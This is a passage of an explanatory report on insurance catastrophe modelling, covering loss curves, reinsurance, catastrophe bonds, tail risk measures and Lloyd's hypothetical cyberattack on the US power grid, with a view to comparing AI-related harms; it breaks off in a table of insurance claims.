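# Catastrophe models and loss curves for cyberattacks and pandemics, and their use in AI risk assessment

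## What catastrophe models are for, and why AI risk assessors look to them

A catastrophe model is a computer model that insurers use to estimate losses from rare, very large events. It combines a long list of possible events with data on the buildings, companies or people that an insurer covers. Its main output is an exceedance-probability (EP) curve, which gives the yearly chance of exceeding each size of loss. Catastrophe modelling began in the late 1980s with natural disasters. Modellers now cover terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics as well as hurricanes and earthquakes, and insurers call each of these causes of loss a peril. AI risk assessors are interested in the models because AI could contribute to harms as different as a blackout and an epidemic, and a loss curve is one way to put both on the same scale.

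### When one event hits many policies

Most insurance works because claims are numerous and mostly independent. *How Do Property and Casualty Insurers Manage Risk?* (2015), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of car insurance. An insurer can't predict whether a given driver will crash next year, but if it covers 100,000 drivers, it can predict its total claims within a narrow range, because one driver's accident doesn't make another's more likely. It sets the premium by taking the average claim per driver from past years and adding its costs and a margin.

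An invented example shows where this fails. Suppose 100,000 houses each have a 1% yearly chance of total loss. If the losses come from independent house fires, the average is 1,000 houses a year, and only about one year in 200 has more than about 1,080 losses. If the houses all stand on one stretch of coast, and a single storm destroys either all of them or none, the average is still 1,000 a year, but 99 years in 100 have no losses and the other has 100,000. An insurer that charged only the average loss would probably look very profitable for decades, then owe a hundred times its yearly income.

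Insurers call this accumulation: many policies suffering losses from the same event. Selling more policies on the same coast makes it worse.

Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, is the standard real example. The storm did $27 billion of damage (the economic loss), according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). Insurance covered $15.5 billion of that (the insured loss), and eight insurance companies failed. After landfall, modellers put the insured loss at up to $13 billion, according to a draft primer on catastrophe models by NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators. Insurers who relied only on their own past claims did not believe the loss could be so high, but even that estimate was too low.

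NAIC (2025), in the final primer, points out that an insurer who relies on past claims may also overestimate future losses if the record includes a large hurricane. A few decades of records contain too few large storms to give a stable average, and over that time people build new houses under new building codes.

### Reinsurance and the 1-in-200-year standard

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. In the simplest kind the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the losses. For catastrophes, insurers more often want the kind that pays only above a threshold. The Chicago Fed gives the example of a Californian fire insurer that expects $1.5 million of claims in an average year but could face more than $10 million in a bad wildfire season. It buys cover for losses between $10 million and $110 million, and five reinsurers split this into layers of $20 million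 each. The loss at which a layer starts to pay is its attachment point, and the loss that uses it up is its exhaustion point. (Above $110 million the insurer is on its own again, a detail that is easy to forget.)

This works because a large reinsurer can cover Californian fires, Japanese earthquakes and European windstorms, which are largely unrelated. The law of large numbers therefore partly applies across many regions, even though it fails within one.

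How much reinsurance a line of business buys is therefore a rough sign of how badly its losses accumulate. In 2013 US insurers passed 4.3% of their car premiums and 39.5% of their aircraft premiums to reinsurers. Travelers, a large insurer active in every state, passed on 7.7% of its premiums, while a company that sold almost only Florida homeowners' policies passed on 58%. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) estimates that the share for cyber insurance is probably around half, compared with 10% to 15% for mature lines such as property.

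Regulators respond to the same problem by making insurers hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Solvency II directive ties the required capital to a confidence level of 99.5% over one year (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor). The chance that a year's losses use up all of that capital should be no more than 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rules, therefore describes the target as surviving everything except risks that occur less than once in 200 years.

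The 200 years are an average, so such a loss could happen two years in a row or not for centuries. The chance of one in any ten years is about 5%. The rule also covers the whole company, including its investments and the debts others owe it, so the capital has to absorb more than hurricane losses. Nobody has 200 years of comparable claims, so an insurer with a lot of coastal property has to use a model to estimate its 1-in-200-year storm loss.

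### The parts of a catastrophe model

The NAIC and the modelling company Verisk describe much the same steps. A single house in Florida, with invented numbers, can illustrate them.

The first part is the event set, a large catalogue of simulated hurricanes, most of which have never happened. Modellers build it from weather records and physics, and each hurricane has a strength, size, path and yearly rate. One might be a severe storm that comes ashore near Miami at a rate of 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years on average.

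The model then calculates the storm's intensity, which is the wind speed at every place along its path, allowing for the terrain. At this house the gusts reach 130 miles an hour.

The insurer supplies the exposure data, such as each building's address, insured value, materials, age and roof type. This house is wooden, was built in 1985 and is insured for $400,000. Insurers' records often have gaps, which the model fills with default assumptions. Knowing only a postcode is especially bad for floods and wildfires, because the danger can change a great deal over a short distance.

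Vulnerability is how much damage a given wind would do to the house. Models estimate it with a damage function, an equation that gives the expected damage to a type of building at each wind speed, with a margin of uncertainty. For an old wooden house in a 130-mile-an-hour wind, it might give 25% of the house's value, or $100,000 in this example. A stronger connection between roof and walls would lower that figure.

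Last come the policy terms. If the owner bears the first $10,000, the insured loss is $90,000, before any reinsurance.

The model repeats this for every house and adds up the losses to get the storm's total loss, which is listed in a table with the storm's yearly rate. Once the table covers every storm in the event set, the modeller can calculate the average annual loss and the EP curve. These results do not forecast next year's weather. NAIC warns that different models can give significantly different results for the same set of houses, and some insurers combine several models.

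### What replaces the wind

The same five parts carry over to cyberattacks and pandemics, at least on paper.

| Part | Hurricane | Cyberattack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Simulated storms | Attacks and outages, such as self-spreading malware or the failure of a cloud provider | Outbreaks of pathogens that differ in contagiousness and deadliness |
| Intensity or spread | Wind speed at each address | Number of organisations hit, and how long their systems stay down | Infections over time in each country |
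| Exposure | Buildings, by location and value | Companies, by revenue and by the technology they depend on | People, by age and country, and businesses that may have to close |
| Vulnerability | Damage at a given wind speed | Cost of an outage or data theft, given backups and security | Illness and deaths per infection, given age, immunity and medical care |
| Policy terms | Deductibles and limits | Limits, waiting periods, exclusions for war | Sums payable on death, exclusions for disease |

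The main difference with cyberattacks is that geography doesn't confine the damage. An insurer can spread its wind risk by covering one house in Florida and another in Japan, but covering a company in each place may not spread its cyber risk if both run on the same cloud service. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* uses the farming term monoculture for large numbers of organisations that share the same software or provider, so that one flaw exposes them all. Modellers therefore need to map which organisations depend on which software and suppliers. The cyber modelling company CyberCube builds its scenarios around single points of failure, meaning suppliers whose breakdown would spread to a great many customers.

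Shared software is only one cause of very large losses. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes common-cause failures, such as those from shared software, from cascading failures, where trouble at one firm disrupts the firms that rely on it, and from independent failures that follow the same incident.

The event set is the weaker part because attackers, unlike hurricanes, choose their targets and learn from last year's defences. Terrorism modellers faced this problem earlier. NAIC notes that they have little history to work from, so they rely on expert judgment to estimate how often attacks happen, or leave out probabilities and use "what-if" scenarios for places such as Lower Manhattan. For cyber models, NAIC reports considerable inconsistencies between companies, including in how they define their scenarios.

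Pandemic models simulate contagion where hurricane models simulate wind. Distance delays an epidemic but does not reliably stop it, so the same event can produce claims on life insurance policies on two continents. An epidemic's course also depends on how people respond. A government that closes schools changes the number of infections and may also add to business losses. Hurricane models have no equivalent, because people's decisions do not alter the wind once a storm has formed.

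### How a catastrophe bond works

After Hurricane Andrew, many insurers and reinsurers cut back on coastal risks, and the industry looked for capital elsewhere. Catastrophe bonds, which appeared in the mid-1990s, let pension funds, hedge funds and other investors take on risk that a reinsurer would otherwise carry. Artemis, a news site that tracks the market, reports in *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026) that investors held almost $65.6 billion of these bonds by the end of June 2026.

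*Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) describes how these bonds work. The sponsor, usually an insurer or reinsurer seeking protection, sets up a legally separate special-purpose company, which sells the bond. The investors' money goes into very safe assets such as US Treasury bills, which serve as collateral. Investors receive a regular coupon made up of the interest on the collateral and a premium from the sponsor. If no defined catastrophe happens during the term, typically three years, they get their money back. If one does, some or all of the money goes to the sponsor, which therefore doesn't depend on a reinsurer's ability to pay.

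The Chicago Fed gives the example of Mariah Re, a bond from November 2010 that protected the insurer American Family Mutual against thunderstorms and tornadoes in the United States. Investors put up $100 million, and the insurer paid them 6.25% a year. Investors would start losing money once estimated losses to the whole insurance industry passed $825 million, the bond's attachment point. Each further dollar of industry losses would cost them a dollar, until the bond was exhausted at $925 million.

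The 2011 tornado season was the worst on record at that time. By the end of October, the official estimate was $836.6 million, which meant the investors would lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later AIR Worldwide, the modelling company that produced the estimate, moved one Kansas storm from its "non-metro" category to its "metro" category, which carried a higher weight. This raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and the investors lost all the money they had invested.

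The trigger is the rule that decides payment, and Mariah Re's was an industry-loss trigger. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses. It fits the sponsor's needs best, but investors cannot see inside the sponsor's business, and a sponsor with cover has less reason to be careful about claims. Indemnity bonds take two to three years to pay on average. A parametric trigger depends on a physical measurement. New York's transport authority, for example, sponsored a bond that pays when water at certain tidal gauges reaches a set height. Industry-loss and parametric bonds typically pay in about three months.

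The price of that speed is basis risk, the risk that the payment does not match the harm: the subway could flood while the gauges stay just under the line. Sponsors mostly prefer the closer match, and 81% of the money raised in the first half of 2026 came with indemnity triggers. (A fourth kind, which uses a model's estimate of the sponsor's losses, has almost disappeared.)

Investors have also taken on the risk of mass deaths in this way. Artemis' *Cat bond losses* lists a $120 million bond from the reinsurer Swiss Re with a trigger based on death rates in Britain and the United States. The rates rose so far that investors lost the whole principal.

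The offering documents for these bonds normally include the modelled probabilities of attachment and exhaustion, which are useful for checking a loss curve. In the example from Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals So You Want to Issue a Cat Bond*, a bond covers $200 million of losses above $500 million, so the two figures are the probabilities that losses reach $500 million and $700 million. These are two points on the sponsor's EP curve, and investors price the risk of losses between them.

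### The problem in AI risk assessment

People who assess the dangers of advanced AI mostly test each threat separately, such as whether a system could help someone make a pathogen, build a chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computer networks. Each field has its own experts and its own standard for an alarming result. Assessors usually try to measure uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using AI. But uplift in virology and uplift in hacking have no common unit, so nobody can add them up or say with much confidence which deserves more safety work. Some laws and company policies set a threshold of harm in deaths or dollars, but this doesn't provide a way to compare how likely different threats are to cross it.

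A loss curve would in principle supply the missing unit. For each threat, it would give the yearly chance of, say, more than $10 billion of damage or more than 1,000 deaths, both with and without AI. It is much less clear whether anyone can draw such a curve well enough to use it. The answer depends on asking separately whether people can measure the harm, estimate its probability, and insure it, because it is easy to mistake a no to one of these questions for a no to all three.

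Engineers can estimate what a terrorist bomb of a given size would do to a given building, but the yearly chance of such an attack remains a matter of judgment. Insurance can fail even where the probability is fairly well understood. Seismologists study the odds of Californian earthquakes closely, yet the Northridge earthquake of 1994 cost insurers more than all the earthquake premiums collected in the state over the previous 80 years. Many private companies then cut their cover or left the market, and California set up a public insurer to fill the gap.

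In the example of the invented coast, the price of insurance can be the obstacle even though everybody knows the probability exactly. To be sure it can pay, the insurer needs access to capital worth 100,000 houses. If the suppliers of that capital charge 5% a year for putting it at risk, the insurer must pay them the value of 5,000 houses a year, on top of an average annual loss of 1,000 houses. The premium is then about six times the average loss, and many homeowners would refuse to pay it.

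Insurers also sell cover for events that have no agreed probability. Companies around the world paid about $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2023, according to Pain, while the models behind those policies still differed on what a cyber catastrophe would look like.

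## How a list of possible events becomes a loss curve

A catastrophe model produces a table that lists each simulated event, its yearly rate and its loss. Turning this table into an EP curve takes only a little probability theory. The method is the same for hurricanes, cyberattacks and pandemics, and it works for deaths as well as dollars. The invented table below has five rows, while real ones have many thousands.

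| Loss | Yearly rate | Combined rate of events this large or larger | Chance of at least one in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.100 | 0.156 | 14.4% | 7 years |
| $5 billion | 0.040 | 0.056 | 5.4% | 18 years |
| $20 billion | 0.010 | 0.016 | 1.59% | 63 years |
| $50 billion | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.598% | 167 years |
| $200 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.100% | 1,000 years |

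### The largest event in a year

Suppose a modeller wants to know the chance that at least one event next year costs more than $30 billion. Only the two largest events cost that much. Their rates are 0.005 and 0.001 a year, which add up to 0.006.

Modellers usually assume that events arrive independently and at a steady rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If such events occur at a rate of 0.006 a year, each millionth of the year has a 0.006/1,000,000 chance of containing one. The chance that none of these intervals contains an event is (1 − 0.006/1,000,000)^1,000,000, which is almost exactly exp(−0.006), or 99.402%. The chance of at least one event in the year is therefore 0.598%.

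The same argument works for any loss x:

chance that some event exceeds x in a year = 1 − exp(−Λ(x))

Here Λ(x) is the sum of the rates of all events with losses larger than x. Plotting this chance against x gives the occurrence curve, which describes the largest single event in a year. With five events, the curve falls in steps. The chance is 0.598% for every x from $20 billion up to just under $50 billion, then drops to 0.1%. Real curves are smoother, partly because they include more events and partly because the loss from each event is uncertain. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes a commercial format that gives every event an average loss, a spread around it and a maximum.

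For rare events, the exponential hardly changes the result. Adding the two rates gives 0.6%. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives each event a yearly probability and multiplies together the chances of each one not happening, which leads to 0.5995% here. The exponential matters more for frequent events. Events of $1 billion or more happen every 6.4 years on average, but their return period in the table is 6.9 years because a year with two of them still counts as one year. If something happens monthly, its yearly chance is practically 100%, so a return period based on that chance doesn't show how often it happens.

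### The total for the year

An insurer that suffers two medium-sized catastrophes in one year has to pay for both, so it also needs the aggregate curve, which describes the year's total loss. The total is a compound Poisson sum, which adds up the random losses from a random number of events. There is usually no simple formula for its curve, so modellers estimate it by simulation.

For the invented table, the computer first draws the number of events in a year from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.156, the sum of all five rates. For each event, it then picks a row of the table, with each row's probability proportional to its rate, so it picks the $1 billion event 64% of the time and the $200 billion event 0.6% of the time. It adds up the year's losses, records the total and moves on to the next year. In 100,000 simulated years, about 85,600 have no event and about 1,100 have two or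 more.

The modeller then sorts the years by total loss, largest first. The exceedance probability of each total is its rank divided by the number of years. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* explains that in a 10,000-year simulation, the 40th-largest total is the 1-in-250-year loss. Sorting the same years by their largest event gives the occurrence curve, which should match the formula.

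Only years with more than one event can make the two curves differ, so the gap between them is never larger than the chance of such a year, which here is 1.1%. In a given year, the chance that a single event costs more than $20 billion is 0.60%, and the chance that all events together cost more than that is 0.73%. Most of the difference comes from years in which the $20 billion event and a smaller one both occur.

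The choice of curve depends on the contract. According to Homer and Li, insurers often use the occurrence curve to choose how much catastrophe reinsurance to buy, since that cover normally applies to one event at a time. If events cluster, the Poisson assumption underestimates how many years have several events. Homer and Li therefore also give the formula for a negative binomial distribution, which allows more clustering.

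### Average, probable maximum and tail

The average annual loss is each event's rate times its loss, added up:

0.1 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.005 × 50 + 0.001 × 200 = $0.95 billion

The $200 billion event contributes $0.2 billion of this, as much as the $5 billion event that happens forty times as often.

To describe bad years, insurers mostly quote the probable maximum loss (PML), a term that poorly describes what they now mean by it. According to the documentation for the actuarial software package aggregate, the term comes from fire insurance in the early 1900s, when it meant the largest loss a building was likely to suffer from one fire if its protection systems worked. In catastrophe modelling, the 1-in-200 PML is the smallest loss that has no more than a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. In the example this is $50 billion, because the chance of exceeding $20 billion is 0.598%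 and the chance of exceeding $50 billion is 0.1%. The aggregate curve also gives $50 billion. Homer and Li warn that people use "PML" loosely, sometimes for the largest event, sometimes for the year's total, and sometimes for any large loss they have in mind.

The PML is the smallest loss among the worst 0.5% of years, so it is closer to a minimum than a maximum. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori make the same point about value at risk, which is what banks call this kind of figure. They note that value at risk is the least a portfolio can lose in its worst 5% of cases, though people often define it as the most.

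Tail value at risk avoids the problem by averaging the losses in the worst years. In 100,000 simulated years, the worst 0.5% are 500 years. About 100 of them have the $200 billion event, and the other 400 have the $50 billion event:

(100 × 200 + 400 × 50) / 500 = $80 billion

This uses the largest event in each year. Using yearly totals adds a little less than $1 billion.

The exact definition matters when a table has few events. About 500 simulated years have the $50 billion event as their largest, but only 400 of them belong in the calculation. Averaging all the years with a loss of at least $50 billion would give $75 billion, and averaging only the years with a loss above $50 billion would give $200 billion. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several such definitions and favour the one that takes exactly the worst stated share of cases, splitting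 an event if necessary. ("Expected shortfall" is the bankers' name for tail value at risk.)

Now suppose that the modeller discovers an error, and the largest event would cost $400 billion instead of $200 billion.

| | Largest event costs $200 billion | Largest event costs $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $0.95 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 1-in-200 PML | $50 billion | $50 billion |
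| Tail value at risk, worst 0.5% of years | about $80 billion | about $120 billion |

The PML would stay at $50 billion even if the event cost $10 trillion. A company that holds capital equal to its 1-in-200 PML can therefore meet the standard without knowing how large its losses could be in the years that exceed it.

### Why probable maximum losses do not add up

Someone who has a PML for cyberattacks and another for pandemics may want to add them. The sum can be wrong in either direction.

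Suppose the two perils are independent, and each has a 0.4% chance per year of causing a $100 billion loss and otherwise causes none. For each peril alone, the chance of a loss is below 0.5%, so the 1-in-200 PML is zero. The chance that at least one strikes in a year is 1 − 0.996 × 0.996, or 0.798%, which is above 0.5%, so their combined 1-in-200 PML is $100 billion. If a company assigned each peril to a different department, both departments could correctly report a PML of zero, even though the company would face a loss of at least $100 billion about once every 125 years.

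Tail value at risk avoids this problem. For each peril, the worst 0.5% of years are the 0.4% of all years with a $100 billion loss and another 0.1% with no loss, so the average loss is $80 billion. For the two perils combined, the figure is slightly over $100 billion, less than the $160 billion sum of the separate figures. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the tail value at risk of a combination is never more than the sum of its parts' tail values at risk, as long as the average losses are finite. Adding the separate figures therefore gives an upper limit on the combined figure, which adding PMLs does not.

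With real portfolios, adding PMLs more often overstates the total, because different regions rarely have their worst years together. Verisk gives the example of a company with one portfolio in Florida and another in Texas and Louisiana. Their separate 1-in-100 losses add up to $981 million, but the combined 1-in-100 loss is $902 million. At the 1-in-20 level, the sum is slightly too low, at $124.5 million compared with a combined loss of $126 million.

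The correct way to combine two sets of results is to add the losses within each simulated year, then sort the years by total loss. This requires both sets to use the same simulated years. If one storm damages both portfolios, or one cyberattack hits customers of two insurers, sampling the two event tables separately misses that connection and understates the combined risk. Average annual losses, however, can be added directly, whether or not the perils are independent.

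### Heavy tails

The invented table stops at $200 billion because somebody decided to stop there. To estimate larger losses than any on record, statisticians often fit a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, to the largest known losses. Above some starting size θ, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer if α is 2, ten times rarer if α is 1, and only about six times rarer if α is 0.8.

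If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. Losses can be grouped into bands of $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on. When α is exactly 1, losses in each band are ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the one before, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, and there are infinitely many bands. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the last. The variance, which measures how widely losses spread around the mean, is infinite when α is 2 or less. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but a few huge losses dominate it, and the average of past losses can stay far from it for a long time.

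In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) acknowledge that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, but they defend models with an infinite mean because such models often fit observed losses better. A modeller can cap the losses, but the average loss then depends on the cap. If losses start at $1 billion and have a tail index of 0.8, raising the cap from $100 billion to $1 trillion raises the average loss per event from about $8.6 billion to about $16 billion. With an index of 1.5, the same change raises the average only from $2.8 billion to $2.9 billion.

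Researchers disagree about which case applies to real catastrophes. Chen and Wang collect published tail indices of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, around 0.7 for some wind losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) finds a lighter tail for economic losses from extreme events. Its central estimate corresponds to an index of 2.5, with a plausible range from about 1.5 to 6, so the mean is finite though the variance may not be. These estimates rest on few events. A common method uses only the largest 1% to 5% of recorded losses, or 10 to 50 out of 1,000.

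A recent cyber study illustrates how heavily estimates of extreme losses depend on the tail index. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with several victims each. Because the claims did not show the full economic losses, they measured an event's size by its number of victims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. By extrapolating, they estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in those five years should happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

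Their statistical test shows that the data are compatible with a power law, but it can't show that the same law holds for events a hundred times larger than any in the sample, or that losses keep growing in proportion to the number of victims. The 206-year figure is a reasonable first estimate, but it rests on much less evidence than an estimate of a 1-in-200-year hurricane loss.

An index below 1 also undermines the usual case for spreading risk. Suppose two parties share two independent losses with the same Pareto tail, so that each bears the average instead of one loss alone. For very large x, the average exceeds x almost always because one of the two losses exceeds 2x by itself. With an index of 2, each loss is a quarter as likely to exceed 2x as to exceed x, so sharing halves the chance of an extreme result. With an index of 0.8, each is 57% as likely, so sharing makes an extreme result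 about 15% more likely. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, 2022) proves the stronger result that pooling losses of this kind raises the value at risk at every level. An insurer can avoid this problem by writing limits into its policies, which cap what it pays but not the economic loss.

### Simulation noise and doubt about the model

Errors in an EP curve are easy to fix if they come from running too short a simulation, but not if they come from a flaw in the model.

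In a 10,000-year simulation of the invented table, the $200 billion event should occur in about 10 of the simulated years. By chance it might occur in 7 or 13, which would move the estimated tail value at risk from $80 billion to $71 billion or $89 billion. Simulating a million years would typically bring the estimate within about $1 billion of the right answer.

But "right" here only means that the answer follows from the table. If the true rate of the largest event is 0.003 instead of 0.001, the tail value at risk is about $140 billion, though the PML is still $50 billion. Running more simulations from the same table won't reveal the error.

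Guin distinguishes aleatory from epistemic uncertainty in *Modeling Fundamentals Understanding Uncertainty*. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of the events themselves, which the curve is meant to describe. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data and incomplete science, so more research can in principle reduce it. It affects both the event set and the damage estimates. Where scientists disagree, for example over how warm seas affect hurricane landfalls, Verisk offers alternative event sets.

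Running several models on the same policies gives some idea of the epistemic part. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association does this with four commercial models. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives these results for its policies at the end of November 2025, in billions of dollars:

| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-50 | 1-in-250 | 1-in-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | 0.41 | 4.2 | 11.1 | 21.0 |
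| Verisk | 0.49 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 22.4 |
| Impact Forecasting | 0.35 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| Cotality | 0.33 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

The highest figure in each column is about 40% to 50% above the lowest. The choice of model matters because Texas law requires the association to have funding for at least its 1-in-50 loss, and the models' estimates of that loss differ by $1.4 billion. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the value of the association's insured property grew by 12%, while its estimated average annual loss rose by 19% in Verisk's model and fell by 1% in Cotality's. Both models were updated between the two estimates.

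The true uncertainty is probably wider than the gap between models, since they rely on much the same record of past hurricanes and can share its errors. In 1999, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that, for an insurer operating across the United States, the plausible range for a hurricane PML at the 1-in-100 level or beyond ran from 50% to 230% of the model's figure. Even that range had only a 68% chance of containing the true value. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) repeats this estimate and adds that better models have since narrowed the range.

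Assumptions about how perils are connected matter most for the largest losses. *Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance* (Karimi, Salavati and Shokrollahi, 2026) compared models that gave each peril the same losses but linked the perils differently, for example by letting a wildfire raise the risk of a later debris flow. In simulations with invented data, the links had little effect on the price of a middle layer of reinsurance but materially changed the price of the highest layers.

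Many insurers average several models, and they can average either the dollar losses or the probabilities. Suppose a second model agrees with the invented table except that it gives the $200 billion event a rate of 0.006, which makes its 1-in-200 PML $200 billion. Averaging the two PMLs gives $125 billion, a loss that neither model contains. Averaging the probabilities gives a 0.35% chance of exceeding $50 billion, which is below 0.5%, so the PML is $50 billion, as in the first model. Homer and Li describe both methods and note that presentations to managers and regulators usually show averaged dollar amounts.

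### A curve with real losses behind it

Natural catastrophes are the best available benchmark. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* gives points on an aggregate curve for insured property losses worldwide, from models covering more than 120 countries and regions. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the row of simple sums is added here for comparison.

| Region | Average annual loss | 1-in-100 | 1-in-250 |
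|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 124 | 433 | 565 |
| Europe | 24 | 101 | 128 |
| Asia | 10 | 58 | 79 |
| Latin America | 7 | 67 | 100 |
| Oceania | 5 | 35 | 46 |
| Simple sum | 170 | 694 | 918 |
| World, as modelled | 171 | 477 | 606 |

The regional average annual losses add up to the overall average, apart from rounding. Adding the regional 1-in-100 losses gives a figure 45% higher than the overall 1-in-100 loss, because a terrible year in North America is rarely also a terrible year in Asia.

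The world curve is also relatively flat. Its 1-in-20 loss is $309 billion, so a loss more than twelve times rarer is only about twice as large. Between the same return periods, the Texan association's loss rises nearly sixfold in the RMS model, and the loss in the invented example rises tenfold, from $5 billion to $50 billion. The worldwide total is flatter because it combines many perils and regions, and 40% of its average comes from severe thunderstorms, which cause losses every year. A peril that causes almost no loss in most years and a disaster in a few has a much steeper curve.

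Insurers can check the lower part of the curve against many real claims. Verisk's models cover the kinds of events that caused 94% of worldwide insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025, so the true curve should be slightly higher than the modelled one. After adjustment for inflation and the growth of insured property, actual losses averaged $139 billion a year over the last five years, below the modelled average of $171 billion. Verisk, which sells the models, attributes the difference to luck. That is plausible, since rare disasters pull the long-run average above the loss in a typical year, but five years are too few to rule out that the models overestimate losses.

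Claims are little help with the upper part of the curve because, if the curve is right, a decade has a 90% chance of containing no 1-in-100 year and a 96% chance of containing no 1-in-250 year. The curve has also risen quickly since 2021, when Verisk put the average annual loss at $87 billion and the 1-in-100 loss at $285 billion. The rise reflects more property, higher building costs and new or revised models, so part of it is a change in the estimate rather than in the danger. Cyber risk has no comparable record, though the modelled probabilities published with cyber catastrophe bonds imply a few points on its curve.

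## The Lloyd's scenario of a cyberattack on the US power grid

Insurers with no record of past losses can still estimate what one hypothetical event would cost them. Risk modellers call this a deterministic scenario, whereas a probabilistic model includes many events, each with a yearly rate.

*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) is a detailed early scenario for cyber risk. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies developed it with Lloyd's, a London insurance market. It describes a hypothetical cyberattack that blacks out the north-eastern United States, and estimates an economic loss of $243 billion to just over $1 trillion and an insured loss of $21 billion to $71 billion.

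### From damaged generators to days without power

In the scenario, an unidentified group hides malware in the control rooms of power stations and uses it one July to damage 50 generators. These are only about 7% of the region's 676 large generators, but losing them so quickly destabilises the grid, and other power stations disconnect to avoid damage. The power fails in 15 states and Washington, DC, which together have 93 million residents and produce 32% of US economic output.

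About half the area has power again within three days. Restoring power to the rest takes longer, partly because power companies won't reconnect undamaged generators until they know what damaged the others. Parts of New York City have no power for up to two weeks.

A restoration curve shows the share of the region still without power on each day. The researchers measured the area under this curve in "city-days". Despite the name, one city-day means that the whole region loses power for one day, or half the region for two days.

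They worked out a standard variant (S1), a slower recovery (S2) and an extreme variant (X1).

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% of the region has power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| City-days without power | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct losses to customers | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| GDP loss over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
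| Insured loss | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |
| Insured loss as a share of GDP loss | 8.8% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

The attack damages the same number of generators in S1 and S2, though somewhat more severely in S2. Losses roughly double from S1 to S2 because the region takes longer to recover.

### Two estimates of the economic loss

Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) sets out the calculation of direct losses. The region normally uses 951 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. In S1 the undelivered electricity is therefore

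951 × 3.78 / 365 = 9.85 TWh

Power companies would have sold the undelivered electricity for about $1.15 billion. To estimate how much their customers would lose without it, the researchers used a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, since they had no equally detailed figures for the United States. In a 48-hour power cut, each missing kilowatt-hour costs about $37 in wholesale and retail trade and $3 in manufacturing. Wholesalers and retailers in the region would miss 0.387 TWh, so they would lose $14.35 billion. The total for all sectors is $60.9 billion, more than fifty times the price of the electricity.

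For most sectors the cost per kilowatt-hour falls as a power cut goes on, because the first hour does the most harm. The researchers had no figures beyond 48 hours, so they applied the 48-hour cost to the whole blackout and treated the result as a worst case. This makes direct losses proportional to city-days in all three variants, which is unlikely to hold for a city in its third week without power.

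The GDP loss comes from a separate calculation that does not use the $60.9 billion. Here the researchers assumed that a blackout halves consumption and labour productivity wherever the power is out, and stops exports altogether. The region has 29.5% of the US population, so the fall in national consumption over one quarter of the year in S1 is

29.5% × 50% × 3.78 / 91 = 0.61%

They also assumed that market confidence would fall by 5% in S1, 10% in S2 and 20% in X1, and entered all these shocks into a model of the US economy from the forecasting company Oxford Economics. "GDP at risk" is the gap between the model's GDP forecasts with and without the attack, summed over five years. In S1 it is four times the direct loss, even though the economy recovers before the end of the third year.

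GDP at risk includes knock-on effects, such as postponed investment and lost trade, that a count of closed shops would miss. Economists can also calculate it for any disaster that disrupts production, so it could be used to compare different perils. But the result depends on the size of the confidence shocks, which are round numbers that look like judgments rather than measurements. GDP also measures production rather than wealth, so replacing a burnt-out generator adds to GDP even though it only restores what was lost.

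### Who would claim on their insurance

The researchers estimated the claims separately, by type of claimant. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Claimant | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies with damaged generators | 4.5 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| Suppliers that the power companies sue | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
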